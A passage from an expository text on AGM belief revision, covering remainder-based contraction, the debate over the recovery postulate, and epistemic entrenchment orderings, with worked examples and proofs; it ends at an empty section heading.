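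Makinson called any operation that satisfies the five basic postulates other than recovery a withdrawal. The Levi identity turns every withdrawal into a revision that satisfies the six basic postulates, and different withdrawals can yield the same revision. In the example, the agent could give up r by adding w4 alone to the worlds it considers possible, or by adding w2 as well. Adding the belief ¬r then rules out w2, so only w4 remains either way.

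Makinson proved that among all withdrawals that yield the same revision, exactly one satisfies recovery, and that it keeps the most beliefs. It keeps the most because whatever a withdrawal of p retains must be in both K and K * ¬p, and the contraction from the Harper identity retains everything that is in both. Anyone who needs contraction only as a step towards a basic revision can therefore ignore the dispute over recovery. Recovery does matter for the supplementary postulates, since without it conjunctive overlap does not guarantee superexpansion.

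### Building a contraction from remainders

Alchourrón and Makinson began their construction of contraction with the largest parts of a belief set K that an agent can keep when giving up a belief p. Each of these parts, called a remainder of K by p, is a subset of K that does not imply p but would if it contained any more of K.

Every remainder of K = Cn({r, h}) by r leaves out r and r ∧ h. Of the other six sentences in K, r → h and ⊤ can stay, since neither helps to imply r. The remaining four form two pairs, {h, r ∨ h} and {r ↔ h, h → r}. Any sentence from one pair together with any sentence from the other implies r, so the agent can keep only one pair. Keeping the first gives the remainder Cn({h}), and keeping the second gives Cn({r ↔ h}).

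Logic does not favour either of them, so the choice needs something further. A selection function, written γ, picks one or more of the remainders for each sentence that the agent might give up. In partial meet contraction, the agent keeps what the selected remainders have in common:

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

Here K ⊥ p is the set of all remainders of K by p, and ⋂ gives the set of sentences that belong to every selected remainder. An agent that selects only the first remainder gives up r and keeps Cn({h}). An agent that selects only the second keeps Cn({r ↔ h}). An agent that selects both keeps only the sentences they share, Cn({r → h}).

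The agent gives up nothing in two special cases. If K does not contain p, the only remainder is K itself. If p is a logical truth, every set of sentences implies it, so there are no remainders, and γ returns K by definition.

### Selecting one remainder or all of them

Maxichoice contraction always keeps a single whole remainder. Informational economy seems to support this, since keeping anything less gives up beliefs unnecessarily, but the stopped watch example shows that it leaves the agent with too many beliefs.

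Suppose an agent believes p, "it is four o'clock", and has no opinion on q, "there is life after death". If it gives up p by keeping a single remainder, it must keep p ∨ q or p ∨ ¬q. If the remainder lacked both, adding either would make it imply p. Since at least one of the two is true in every possible world, the remainder would already imply p, which no remainder can do. So the agent still believes "it is four o'clock or there is life after death" or "it is four o'clock or there is no life after death". Discovering that its watch has stopped gives it no reason to believe either.

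The oddity becomes more serious when the agent then learns ¬p, that it is not four o'clock. If it kept p ∨ q, it must now believe that there is life after death, and if it kept p ∨ ¬q, that there is not. The same argument works for any other sentence in place of q. Maxichoice contraction by p followed by expansion with ¬p therefore leaves the agent with an opinion on everything its language can express, including the weather on every day in history, even though it has learned only one fact that contradicts its beliefs.

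At the other extreme, the agent selects all the remainders every time. This is full meet contraction, and its results are too small. If K contains p, the agent keeps only those of its beliefs that follow from ¬p:

K ÷ p = K ∩ Cn({¬p})

Full meet contraction gives up too much. This is easier to see in the swan database than in the running example, where the result, Cn({r → h}), looks reasonably cautious. Suppose an agent uses full meet contraction to give up p, "all European swans are white". It also loses its belief that Sweden is part of Europe, and keeps only "if all European swans are white, then Sweden is part of Europe". Each of its other beliefs is weakened to a conditional of this kind unless it follows from ¬p. If the agent then accepts ¬p, these conditionals add nothing, because ¬p already implies them. So K * ¬p is Cn({¬p}), and the agent has lost every earlier belief that doesn't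 follow from ¬p.

Rott describes partial meet contraction, in which the agent keeps what is common to the remainders it prefers, as a natural response to the failures of full meet and maxichoice contraction. Its result always lies between that of full meet contraction and that of some maxichoice contraction. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) proves that every belief set in this range is the result of some partial meet contraction.

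However, neither the definition nor the postulates rule out either extreme. An agent that is always indifferent between remainders satisfies all eight postulates but gives up nearly all its beliefs.

### The two theorems of 1985

In their first theorem, Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation on a belief set K is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies the six basic postulates.

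One direction of the proof shows that every partial meet contraction satisfies the postulates. Only recovery takes some work. Let M be a remainder of K by p, and let q be in K, so that p → q is in K too. Suppose M lacks p → q. Since M is a maximal subset of K that does not imply p, adding p → q would make it imply p. But ¬p implies p → q, so adding ¬p would also make M imply p. Any set that implies p when ¬p is added already implies p on its own, and no remainder of K by p does. Every remainder therefore contains p → q, and so does the intersection of the selected remainders.

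Neil Tennant argued in 1997 that an early version of this proof was faulty. Olsson replied in *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery* that the step Tennant objected to does follow, given an assumption he had overlooked, that M is as large as possible. The computer-checked proofs by Fouillard and colleagues include the result.

In the other direction, one starts with any operation that satisfies the six postulates and has to find a selection function that produces it. Suppose K contains p and p is not a logical truth. The function selects every remainder that contains K ÷ p. What these have in common certainly includes K ÷ p, but it might include more, so the proof has to show that for each belief q that the agent gave up, at least one selected remainder lacks q. It does so in three steps:

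1. By recovery, K ÷ p contains p → q. It does not contain p ∨ q, because the two together imply q.
2. Adding q → p to K ÷ p therefore does not make it imply p. Otherwise K ÷ p would contain (q → p) → p, which is logically equivalent to p ∨ q.
3. Some remainder contains both K ÷ p and q → p. It lacks q, since q and q → p together imply p.

The third step uses compactness and, in the computer-checked version, Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory that guarantees that a suitable remainder exists but gives no way to find it. In a finite language, one can find it by going through the possible worlds.

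A selection function's choice of remainders when the agent gives up r need not be related to its choice when the agent gives up r ∧ h. In a relational selection, the agent compares remainders by a single relation, "at least as good as", and always selects those that are at least as good as every other candidate. If the relation is transitive, the contraction is transitively relational. The second theorem is that an operation on K satisfies all eight postulates if and only if it is a transitively relational partial meet contraction.

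In the example, the relevant remainders are Cn({r}), Cn({h}) and Cn({r ↔ h}). Each leaves open w1 and one other world (w2, w3 and w4 respectively), so ranking the remainders amounts to ranking these other worlds. The agent that connects the hat with the rain considers w4 more plausible than w2 and w3, so it selects Cn({r ↔ h}) whether it gives up r, h or r ∧ h. The agent that saw Oscar leave in his hat ranks w3 above w4, so it keeps h when it gives up r.

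No such relation can produce the pattern that violated conjunctive inclusion, where the agent selects Cn({h}) when it gives up r ∧ h but Cn({r ↔ h}) when it gives up r. All three remainders are candidates when the agent gives up r ∧ h, so selecting Cn({h}) means that it is at least as good as the other two. The agent should then also have selected it when giving up r.

To prove that all eight postulates suffice, we define the relation from the agent's selections. A remainder B is at least as good as a remainder C if the agent selects B at least once, and selects B whenever both are available and it selects C. Conjunctive overlap and conjunctive inclusion ensure that this relation is transitive and reproduces the agent's selections. The relation compares the remainders of only one belief set, so it does not by itself determine how the agent should compare the remainders of the new set K ÷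 p.

### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most controversial contraction postulate. The case for it starts from examples like this one from Fermé and Hansson (2018), *Criticism of the Model*. A man believes he has his latchkey on him. He feels in his left pocket, where he usually keeps it, does not find it, and stops believing he has it. Half a second later he finds the key. It seems right that he should return to everything he believed before.

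Recovery can also be defended in terms of possible worlds. To stop believing that it rains, an agent has to admit that it may be dry, and recovery lets it add only dry worlds to those it considers possible. Fermé thinks critics would find it hard to explain why the agent should also add a world where it rains, such as w2. But he also sees a problem for recovery if the agent considers w2 more plausible than any dry world. The agent must then take a less plausible possibility seriously while still ruling out a more plausible one. Severe withdrawal, an alternative to AGM contraction, adds these more plausible rainy worlds too.

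Critics of recovery rely mainly on two examples by Sven Ove Hansson, which *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* counts among the most convincing. In the first, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A knowledgeable friend then says that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child (s ∨ d). Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now believe s ∨ d without any opinion on whether the child was a boy or a girl, but recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

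This happens because the reader had to keep the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". In a language with only s and d, the reader has no choice about what to keep, because K has only one remainder by s ∨ d, Cn({s ↔ d}). Adding s ∨ d to it restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter.

In the second example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore also that he is a criminal. New information makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, and by recovery they kept the belief "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", they must conclude again that he is a mass murderer.

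Reinhard Niederée showed that the sentences involved need not even be related. Suppose an agent believes that it rains, has no opinion on whether the neighbours own a canary, and then gives up the belief "it rains or the neighbours own a canary". The recovery postulate requires it to keep the belief "if the neighbours own a canary, it rains". If the agent later learns that they own a canary, it must conclude that it rains. If it learns instead that it is not raining, it must conclude that they don't own one.

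Makinson defended recovery by arguing that the counterexamples rely on the reasons for beliefs, which K, a set of sentences, does not include. The reader believes in Cleopatra's son only because of the book, so once the book is discredited, nothing supports the conditional about her children. But someone with separate evidence that any child of Cleopatra's had a sibling of the other sex could have the same belief set, and would be right to believe in both children again on learning that she had a child. Makinson finds no convincing counterexample for what he calls a "naked" theory, a belief set without any record of reasons.

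Hansson replied that people's beliefs always come with reasons, and that these reasons guide every intuition about such cases. So if there are no counterexamples with naked theories, there are no confirming examples either, and the latchkey case does not support recovery. But Makinson's explanation of why the Cleopatra case goes wrong still holds.

Another defence is that the examples misdescribe what the agent gives up. In *Recovery recovered*, Glaister argues that a reader who discovers that the book is a novel gives up not just s ∨ d but three sentences at once: s ∨ d, s ∨ ¬d and ¬s ∨ d. The reader must then treat as possible all the worlds that the book had excluded, including those with only a son or only a daughter, so adding s ∨ d afterwards restores neither s nor d. This is the right result, but AGM contraction cannot express it because it takes a single sentence. Contracting by the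 conjunction of the three would not work, since the agent could then keep two of them. The defence therefore saves the postulate by extending contraction to several sentences at once. Spohn also keeps the AGM axioms, and explains apparent counterexamples by pragmatics, that is, by what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning.

Critics might instead replace recovery with a weaker limit on losses. Core-retainment looks like a good candidate, since nobody would want to drop a belief that had nothing to do with p. It allows an agent that gives up p to drop a belief q only if q contributes to K's implying p, that is, only if some subset of K does not imply p but does once q is added.

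Yet for belief sets, core-retainment implies recovery. Take any q in K. Since K is closed under consequence, it contains p → q. Suppose the agent drops p → q when it gives up p. By core-retainment, some subset of K does not imply p on its own but implies p together with p → q. That subset then implies (p → q) → p, which is logically equivalent to p, so it does imply p on its own, a contradiction. The agent must therefore keep every such conditional, as recovery requires.

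Other conditions meant to be milder than recovery have also turned out to imply it. One is relevance, which strengthens core-retainment by requiring that the subset contain everything in K ÷ p. In classical logic, given the other standard postulates, relevance is equivalent to vacuity and recovery together. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) reports that people in the field call this the "pertinacity of recovery".

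The proof shows that the trouble comes from K being closed under consequence. A conditional such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" is in K only because "she had a son" is, but it counts as a belief like any other. It can't help to imply that she had a child, so any rule that keeps the beliefs that don't help to imply the one being given up must keep the conditional too. A belief base is not closed under consequence, so it need not contain the conditional, and recovery can fail.

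Researchers who want to keep belief sets have looked for contractions without recovery, and *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) lists several. One is Levi's, which is based on the view that not all information is worth keeping, so an agent should aim to preserve informational value, meaning information that matters to its inquiries. Levi expands the candidates from remainders to all closed subsets of K that would give the agent an opinion on every sentence once it added ¬p. When the agent with belief set Cn({r, h}) gives up r, this adds Cn({r ∨ h}) and Cn({h → r}) to the two remainders. But a selection from these candidates can again remove everything except the logical truths, so Levi's contraction needs a good measure of informational value to avoid the losses that recovery was meant to prevent.

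Fermé's semi-contraction is more restrained. After giving up p, the agent need not be able to restore its old beliefs by adding p, but K must contain some sentence, not implied by K ÷ p, that would restore them. In a finite language this condition excludes nothing, because the conjunction of all the agent's old beliefs always restores them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how to construct a plausible contraction on belief sets that does not satisfy recovery is still an open issue.

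## The epistemic entrenchment ordering

Partial meet contraction requires an agent to compare remainders, each of which is an infinite set of sentences. Gärdenfors considers these sets overwhelming to work out, so he uses the epistemic entrenchment ordering, which compares single sentences instead.

Gärdenfors starts from the observation that some beliefs matter more than others for planning, scientific investigation and reasoning in general, even if the agent is certain of them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his basic idea was that an agent should first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and overall informational value. An agent that has to choose between a law of nature and a single observation should therefore usually keep the law.

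The notation p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q means that q is more entrenched. The ordering is relative to a particular belief set K, so agents with different belief sets may have different orderings. Gärdenfors compares sentences without assigning them numbers, partly to show how little an agent needs besides logic to determine a unique change of belief.

### The five conditions

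Gärdenfors and Makinson require the ordering to satisfy five conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ s, then p ≤ s | The comparisons form a consistent ranking. |
| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | A sentence is never more entrenched than its consequences. |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q | A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its parts. |
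| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | The sentences at the bottom are those the agent does not believe. |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the top. |

Without transitivity, an agent could be more willing to give up p than q, q than s, and s than p, so none of the three would be the first to give up.

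Dominance follows from the closure of belief sets. An agent that gives up r must also give up r ∧ h, but it can give up r ∧ h and keep r, which is a smaller change. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, explain that an agent that knows it cannot keep p without q has no reason to be more determined to keep p than to keep q. Two sentences that imply each other must therefore be equally entrenched.

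Gärdenfors justifies conjunctiveness by noting that an agent can give up p ∧ q only by giving up p or q. He concludes that the conjunction is as entrenched as one of its parts.

Minimality is largely a convention. An agent can hold a sentence more or less firmly only if it believes it, but the ordering is easier to use if it covers the whole language, so minimality places all other sentences at the bottom. The condition applies only when the belief set is consistent. An inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so without this restriction no sentence could be at the bottom. That would conflict with dominance, which places contradictions at the bottom because they imply every sentence.

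By minimality, a consistent agent believes exactly the sentences it ranks above a contradiction, so the belief set can be recovered from the ordering. Booth, in *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, follows the logician Abhaya Nayak in defining the agent's beliefs this way, which makes the ordering the whole epistemic state.

Under the maximality postulate, only logical truths are maximally entrenched. Huber explains in *Ranking Theory* that an agent never gives these up because doing so could not restore consistency. An agent may hold "Sweden is part of Europe" more firmly than any other belief about geography, but it must hold "it rains or it does not" more firmly still. Critics who think other firmly held beliefs should also be exempt from the success postulate for contraction have the same reason to reject maximality.

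### Comparing any two sentences

The first three conditions imply that any two sentences p and q are comparable, although no condition requires this directly. By conjunctiveness, either p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. In the first case, p ∧ q ≤ q by dominance, since p ∧ q implies q, and so p ≤ q by transitivity. In the second case, the same steps give q ≤ p. The ordering is therefore a complete preorder.

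The same conditions determine how entrenched a conjunction is. Suppose p is no more entrenched than q, so p ≤ q. By dominance, p ∧ q ≤ p. Conjunctiveness gives p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q, and in the second case p ≤ p ∧ q follows by transitivity, because p ≤ q. So p ∧ q is exactly as entrenched as p. Likewise, a conjunction of finitely many sentences is exactly as entrenched as the least entrenched of them.

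Entrenchment therefore cannot be probability. If seven mutually independent sentences each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction has a probability of about 0.48, so it is more likely to be false than true. But if the seven sentences are equally entrenched, their conjunction is exactly as entrenched as each of them.

This difference matters when an agent keeps only what it holds firmly enough. If it keeps every sentence at least as entrenched as some chosen belief, the sentences kept form a belief set. Whatever follows from them follows from finitely many of them, by compactness. The conjunction of those few is as entrenched as its least entrenched conjunct, and by dominance its consequences are at least as entrenched, so the agent keeps them too. Lindström and Rabinowicz call such sets fallbacks, because they are weaker theories the agent can retreat to. A probability threshold does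 not guarantee a belief set. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent would keep both p and q but not p ∧ q.

Entrenchment also differs from probability in how it treats negations. The probabilities of h and ¬h add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. An agent that believes r and has no opinion about the hat puts both h and ¬h at the bottom of its entrenchment ordering. If it comes to believe h, then h rises and ¬h stays at the bottom.

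### A full ordering for rain and Oscar's hat

In a finite language, the easiest way to specify an ordering is to rank the dual atoms, the weakest beliefs that are not logical truths. Each rules out exactly one possible world. K = Cn({r, h}) contains three:

- r ∨ h rules out w4, where it is dry and Oscar is bareheaded.
- r → h rules out w2, where it rains and Oscar is bareheaded.
- h → r, which is equivalent to r ∨ ¬h, rules out w3, where it is dry and Oscar wears his hat.

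The agent that connects the hat with the rain finds w4 the most plausible alternative to w1, so r ∨ h is the dual atom it would give up first. It previously considered w2 and w3 equally plausible. Suppose it now remembers that Oscar has sometimes forgotten his hat in the rain but has never worn it on a dry day. Then it will give up r → h more readily than h → r. Let r ∨ h have rank 1, r → h rank 2 and h → r rank 3.

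Every other belief in K, apart from the logical truths, is equivalent to a conjunction of dual atoms, one for each world it rules out. Its rank is therefore the lowest rank among them:

| Sentence | Equivalent conjunction of dual atoms | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | None | Above all others |
| h → r | h → r | 3 |
| r → h | r → h | 2 |
| r ↔ h | (r → h) ∧ (h → r) | 2 |
| r ∨ h | r ∨ h | 1 |
| r | (r ∨ h) ∧ (h → r) | 1 |
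| h | (r ∨ h) ∧ (r → h) | 1 |
| r ∧ h | (r ∨ h) ∧ (r → h) ∧ (h → r) | 1 |
| The eight sentences outside K | | 0 |

The agent is equally ready to give up the beliefs r, h and r ∨ h, but more reluctant to give up the biconditional r ↔ h.

The same ranks can be found by ranking the worlds, with w1 at 0, w4 at 1, w2 at 2 and w3 at 3. The rank of a sentence is the rank of the lowest-ranked world where it is false. For example, r is false in w3 and w4, so its rank is 1. Sentences outside K are false in w1, so their rank is 0. ⊤ is false in no world, so it ranks highest.

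This ordering satisfies the entrenchment conditions. Transitivity holds because the ranks are numbers. If p implies q, then p is false wherever q is, so q cannot have a lower rank than p. A conjunction is false wherever either of its parts is, so its rank is the lower of theirs. Minimality holds because w1 is the only world with rank 0, and maximality holds because only logical truths are true in every world. Conversely, Booth proves that every entrenchment ordering for a finite language comes from a ranking of worlds.

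By dominance, a disjunction is at least as entrenched as each of its disjuncts, but their ranks do not determine its rank. In the table, r and h both have rank 1, and r ↔ h has rank 2. However, h ∨ (r ↔ h) is equivalent to r → h, which has rank 2, while r ∨ (r ↔ h) is equivalent to h → r, which has rank 3.

The agent that saw Oscar leave in his hat might instead give w3 rank 1, w4 rank 2 and w2 rank 3. Then r has rank 1 and h has rank 2, so this agent holds its belief about the hat more firmly than its belief about the rain.

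### What entrenchment measures

The literature describes a belief's entrenchment as its explanatory value, its usefulness in inquiry or deliberation, or reluctance to give it up. These descriptions do not fit the five conditions equally well.

Ranking beliefs by explanatory value would violate dominance. "All European swans are white" implies "all European swans in this pond are white". The general claim explains more, but under dominance it cannot rank above the claim about the pond. "It rains or it does not" explains nothing, yet it belongs at the top. A promising hypothesis that scientists have not yet accepted ranks at the bottom, no higher than one they have refuted. Klee argues in *Problems with formal models of epistemic entrenchment as applied to scientific theories* that three of the proposed postulates give bizarre results when the ordering represents theoretical importance.

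An agent can still rank a law above particular facts that the law does not imply, such as where the bird in the trap came from. Explanatory value is therefore better understood as one reason for reluctance to give up a belief than as what the ordering measures. The experiments by Vasileiou and colleagues also showed that people do not always protect general rules, although the rules tested were everyday generalisations and not laws of nature.

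A belief can also be useful without our being reluctant to give it up. A traveller may plan a whole day around the belief that the train leaves at nine, yet give it up as soon as a station notice gives the time as ten.

Interpreting entrenchment as reluctance to give up a belief fits the conditions best, since the arguments for dominance and conjunctiveness concern what an agent can keep when it gives something up. Huber, Booth, and Lindström and Rabinowicz all describe entrenchment this way. Rott makes the idea precise in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, where an agent holds p more firmly than q if, on learning that they are not both true, it would keep p and give up q.

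According to Doyle (1990), in *Rational Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors regards entrenchment as more fundamental than the behaviour that the postulates describe. But if entrenchment is defined this way, by what the agent would give up, it cannot explain why the agent gives up one belief and keeps another. It only summarises the agent's choices, though the summary is useful because one ordering covers the agent's responses to every possible input.

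Rott also shows that an agent sometimes keeps a less entrenched belief and gives up a more entrenched one. This contradicts the common slogan, used by Gärdenfors, Makinson and many later writers, that an agent gives up its least entrenched beliefs. In the table, suppose the agent learns that either it rains or Oscar wears his hat, but not both. It can't keep both r (rank 1) and r → h (rank 2), because together they imply that it rains and Oscar wears his hat. According to the slogan, it should give up r. But only w2 and w3 fit the new information, and the agent moves to w2 because it is more plausible, so it keeps r and gives up r → h.

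The reason is that r ranks low only because it is false in w4, which the news has ruled out. Among the remaining worlds, r is false only in w3, the least plausible of all. If the agent had learned only that r and r → h are not both true, it would have moved to w4 and given up r, as Rott's definition requires. The slogan therefore holds when the agent learns only that two beliefs are not both true, but it can fail when the agent learns more.

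Equivalently, the agent first gives up everything with rank 2 or lower, including r, and then recovers r, because h → r and the news together imply it.

### Doubts about a complete ordering

Doyle objects that the theory requires a ranking of all sentences, although most of the subjects that people formalise in AI systems are too incomplete and ambiguous to supply one. He proposes using several partial sets of preferences together to guide revision. Combining them raises a problem familiar from voting theory, and he proves that no method satisfies all his rationality conditions.

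Lindström and Rabinowicz keep a single ordering but let some sentences be incomparable. They replace conjunctiveness with a weaker condition: if p ≤ q and p ≤ s, then p ≤ q ∧ s. An agent that gave up q ∧ s would have to give up q or s, and it is at least as ready to give up p as either of these. This is close to the original argument for conjunctiveness, but it does not by itself support the claim that any two sentences are comparable. If all sentences are comparable, the two conditions are equivalent given the other postulates. Since p ≤ p always holds, the weaker condition gives p ≤ p ∧ q whenever p ≤ q, and conjunctiveness follows.

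Allowing incomparable sentences changes the rule for conjunctions. Suppose an agent cannot decide whether it holds r → h or h → r more firmly. Their conjunction, r ↔ h, is then strictly less entrenched than either. Lindström and Rabinowicz prove that any such ordering consists of the comparisons on which a family of complete orderings agree. They compare this with describing someone's uncertainty by a set of probability functions instead of a single one, but stress that it is only an analogy. The drawback is that the agent may have several equally reasonable ways to revise its beliefs, and the ordering does not determine which one to use.

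Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief revision, questions comparing unrelated beliefs. A scholar believes that her car is parked in front of her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. But suppose she keeps only the beliefs that rank above the one she gives up. Since the ordering is complete, either one belief ranks higher, and giving it up means losing the other too, or they rank equally, and giving up either means losing both.

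Gärdenfors and Makinson avoid this by comparing the belief being given up with disjunctions. Under their rule, the scholar can give up either belief and keep the other if "the car is in front of the house or Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*" is more entrenched than both. This raises another of Hansson's doubts, since he holds that sentences people believe only because they follow from other beliefs, such as "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", should have no standing of their own. The scholar's disjunction is such a sentence, but its place in the ordering decides what she keeps. Similarly, the ranks of r and h in the table come from those of the dual atoms.

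A defender can answer that the disjunction's place does represent something about the scholar. If she learned she was wrong about at least one of the two things, she would not conclude she was wrong about both. This reading makes the ordering easier to understand, but it also shows that an agent needs a view about what would still be true if each of its beliefs, or any combination of them, turned out to be false.

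### Numerical relatives

Necessity measures are the closest numerical counterpart to entrenchment. They come from possibility theory, an alternative to probability that the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade applied to belief revision. A necessity measure N assigns each sentence a number from 0 to 1 and satisfies

N(p ∧ q) = min(N(p), N(q)).

A necessity measure N gives a conjunction the smaller of its conjuncts' values, and entrenchment follows the same rule. The corresponding possibility measure is Π(p) = 1 − N(¬p), so a sentence is fully possible when its negation has zero necessity. The possibility of a disjunction is the larger of its disjuncts' possibilities.

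Dubois and Prade proved that the orderings produced by necessity measures are almost the same as entrenchment orderings. The difference is that maximality requires logical truths to rank above every other sentence, while a necessity measure only has to rank them above contradictions. An agent with a necessity measure can therefore give "Sweden is part of Europe" the value 1 and hold it as firmly as a logical truth.

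*Belief Revision II* (Huber 2013) describes Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions as a way to represent conditional belief. A ranking function assigns each world a whole number as its degree of implausibility, with 0 for the most plausible, and a sentence has the rank of the most plausible world where it is true. The agent's degree of belief in p is the rank of ¬p. If w1, w4, w2 and w3 have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, the degrees of belief are the same as in the table.

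The numbers in the table represent only an order, so replacing 3 with 100 would change nothing. Booth makes the same point about rankings of worlds, where adding empty levels does not change the entrenchment ordering. In Spohn's theory, the differences between the numbers also matter. Given that it is dry, the implausibility of Oscar's wearing his hat is the rank of w3 minus the rank of w4, which is 3 − 1 = 2. If w3 had rank 100, the implausibility would be 99. Spohn's rule uses these differences to calculate new ranks after each change of belief.

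## The theorem that links the postulates to the ordering

An entrenchment ordering ranks sentences by how firmly an agent holds them, and a contraction removes sentences from the agent's belief set. *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (1988) gives a rule for deriving each from the other. The contraction rule uses the ordering to determine which beliefs the agent keeps, and the entrenchment rule uses what the agent keeps to determine the ordering. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it comes from an ordering that meets the five entrenchment conditions.

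### The two bridging rules

The contraction rule is:

q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < p ∨ q or p is a logical truth.

An agent that gives up p therefore keeps an old belief q when it holds "p or q" more firmly than p. The disjunction differs from p only in worlds where p is false, so an agent that holds it more firmly expects q to be true even if p turns out to be false. The clause about logical truths covers sentences that nobody can give up, so the agent keeps all its beliefs.

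The entrenchment rule is:

p ≤ q if and only if p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q) or p ∧ q is a logical truth.

To compare two beliefs p and q, we ask what the agent would do if it had to give up their conjunction. It must drop at least one of them. If it drops p, then q is at least as entrenched as p, and if it drops both, they are equally entrenched.

In the ranked example, r ∨ h has rank 1, r → h has rank 2 and h → r has rank 3. Suppose the agent gives up r, which has rank 1. The contraction rule keeps a belief q if r ∨ q has a rank above 1:

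| Belief q | r ∨ q is equivalent to | Rank of r ∨ q | Does the agent keep q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r ∧ h | r | 1 | No |
| r | r | 1 | No |
| h | r ∨ h | 1 | No |
| r ∨ h | r ∨ h | 1 | No |
| r ↔ h | h → r | 3 | Yes |
| h → r | h → r | 3 | Yes |
| r → h | ⊤ | Above all others | Yes |
| ⊤ | ⊤ | Above all others | Yes |

The agent keeps Cn({r ↔ h}), as one that connects the hat with the rain should.

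The entrenchment rule recovers the ranking from such choices. For example, the conjunction of r → h and h → r is equivalent to r ↔ h. An agent that gives up r ↔ h has to open w2 or w3, and it opens w2 because w2 is more plausible. It then keeps h → r and loses r → h, so h → r is more entrenched.

### From the ordering to the postulates

Suppose an ordering satisfies the five entrenchment conditions, and an agent gives up beliefs by the contraction rule. If p, the sentence to be given up, is a logical truth, the agent keeps all of K and the basic postulates hold trivially, so let p be any other sentence.

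The success postulate follows directly. The agent would keep p only if p ∨ p were more entrenched than p, but the two are logically equivalent and so equally entrenched.

Recovery requires the agent to keep p → q for every old belief q. Under the contraction rule, the agent keeps it if p ∨ (p → q) is more entrenched than p. That disjunction is a logical truth, and by maximality every logical truth is more entrenched than p.

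The proof that K ÷ p is closed under logical consequence uses conjunctiveness. Suppose the agent keeps q and s, so that p ∨ q and p ∨ s both rank above p. Their conjunction is equivalent to p ∨ (q ∧ s). Since a conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct, p ∨ (q ∧ s) also ranks above p, and the agent keeps q ∧ s. The same argument extends to any finite conjunction of sentences the agent keeps. By compactness, anything that follows from K ÷ p follows from such a conjunction, so by dominance the agent keeps it too.

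Inclusion holds because the rule keeps only sentences already in K, and extensionality holds because equivalent sentences are equally entrenched. For vacuity, suppose p is not in K and so ranks at the bottom. If q is in K, then p ∨ q is also in K and ranks above p, so the agent keeps q.

The two postulates about conjunctions also follow from the way conjunctions rank:

- **Conjunctive overlap.** Suppose the agent keeps s when it gives up p and also when it gives up q. Then p ∨ s ranks above p, and q ∨ s ranks above q. The less entrenched of these two disjunctions therefore ranks above the less entrenched of p and q. In other words, (p ∧ q) ∨ s ranks above p ∧ q, so the agent keeps s when it gives up p ∧ q.
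- **Conjunctive inclusion.** Suppose the agent believes p and loses it when it gives up p ∧ q. By the contraction rule, p does not rank above p ∧ q, so the two are equally entrenched. Any s that the agent keeps has (p ∧ q) ∨ s ranked above p ∧ q. The weaker sentence p ∨ s then ranks above p, so the agent also keeps s when it gives up p alone.

### From the postulates to the ordering

Now suppose that an agent's contractions satisfy all eight postulates, and define its ordering by the entrenchment rule. Four of the five conditions take a line or two each:

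- **Dominance.** If p implies q, then giving up p ∧ q is the same as giving up p. By success the agent loses p, so p ≤ q.
- **Conjunctiveness.** An agent that gives up p ∧ q loses p or loses q, by success and closure. If it loses p, then p ≤ p ∧ q, and if it loses q, then q ≤ p ∧ q.
- **Minimality.** If p is not in K, no contraction contains it, so p ≤ q for every q. Conversely, let K be consistent and p ≤ q for every q, including ¬p. Giving up the contradiction p ∧ ¬p changes nothing, by vacuity, so p ≤ ¬p means that p is not in K.
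- **Maximality.** If every sentence is at most as entrenched as p, then so is ⊤. But the agent keeps ⊤ whatever it gives up, so ⊤ ≤ p can hold only if p is itself a logical truth.

Transitivity is harder to prove and uses both postulates about conjunctions. Suppose p ≤ q and q ≤ s. If p ∧ s is a logical truth, p ≤ s holds by definition. Otherwise, suppose the agent gives up the triple conjunction t = p ∧ q ∧ s.

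1. If the agent loses q, it also loses p. Having lost q, it has lost p ∧ q, so by conjunctive inclusion K ÷ t is a subset of K ÷ (p ∧ q). Since p ≤ q, that set does not contain p.
2. In the same way, if the agent loses s, it also loses q, because q ≤ s.
3. By success and closure, the agent loses at least one of p, q and s. Whichever it is, steps 1 and 2 imply that it loses p.
4. If the agent kept p when giving up p ∧ s, it would also keep p when giving up t, by conjunctive overlap. Step 3 excludes this, so it loses p when giving up p ∧ s, and therefore p ≤ s.

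Step 4 also depends on recovery. The sentence t is equivalent to the conjunction of p ∧ s and (p ∧ s) → q. By recovery, an agent that gives up (p ∧ s) → q keeps the conditional ((p ∧ s) → q) → p, which is equivalent to p. So if the agent keeps p when giving up p ∧ s, it keeps p when giving up either conjunct, and by overlap it keeps p when giving up t.

### How each rule undoes the other

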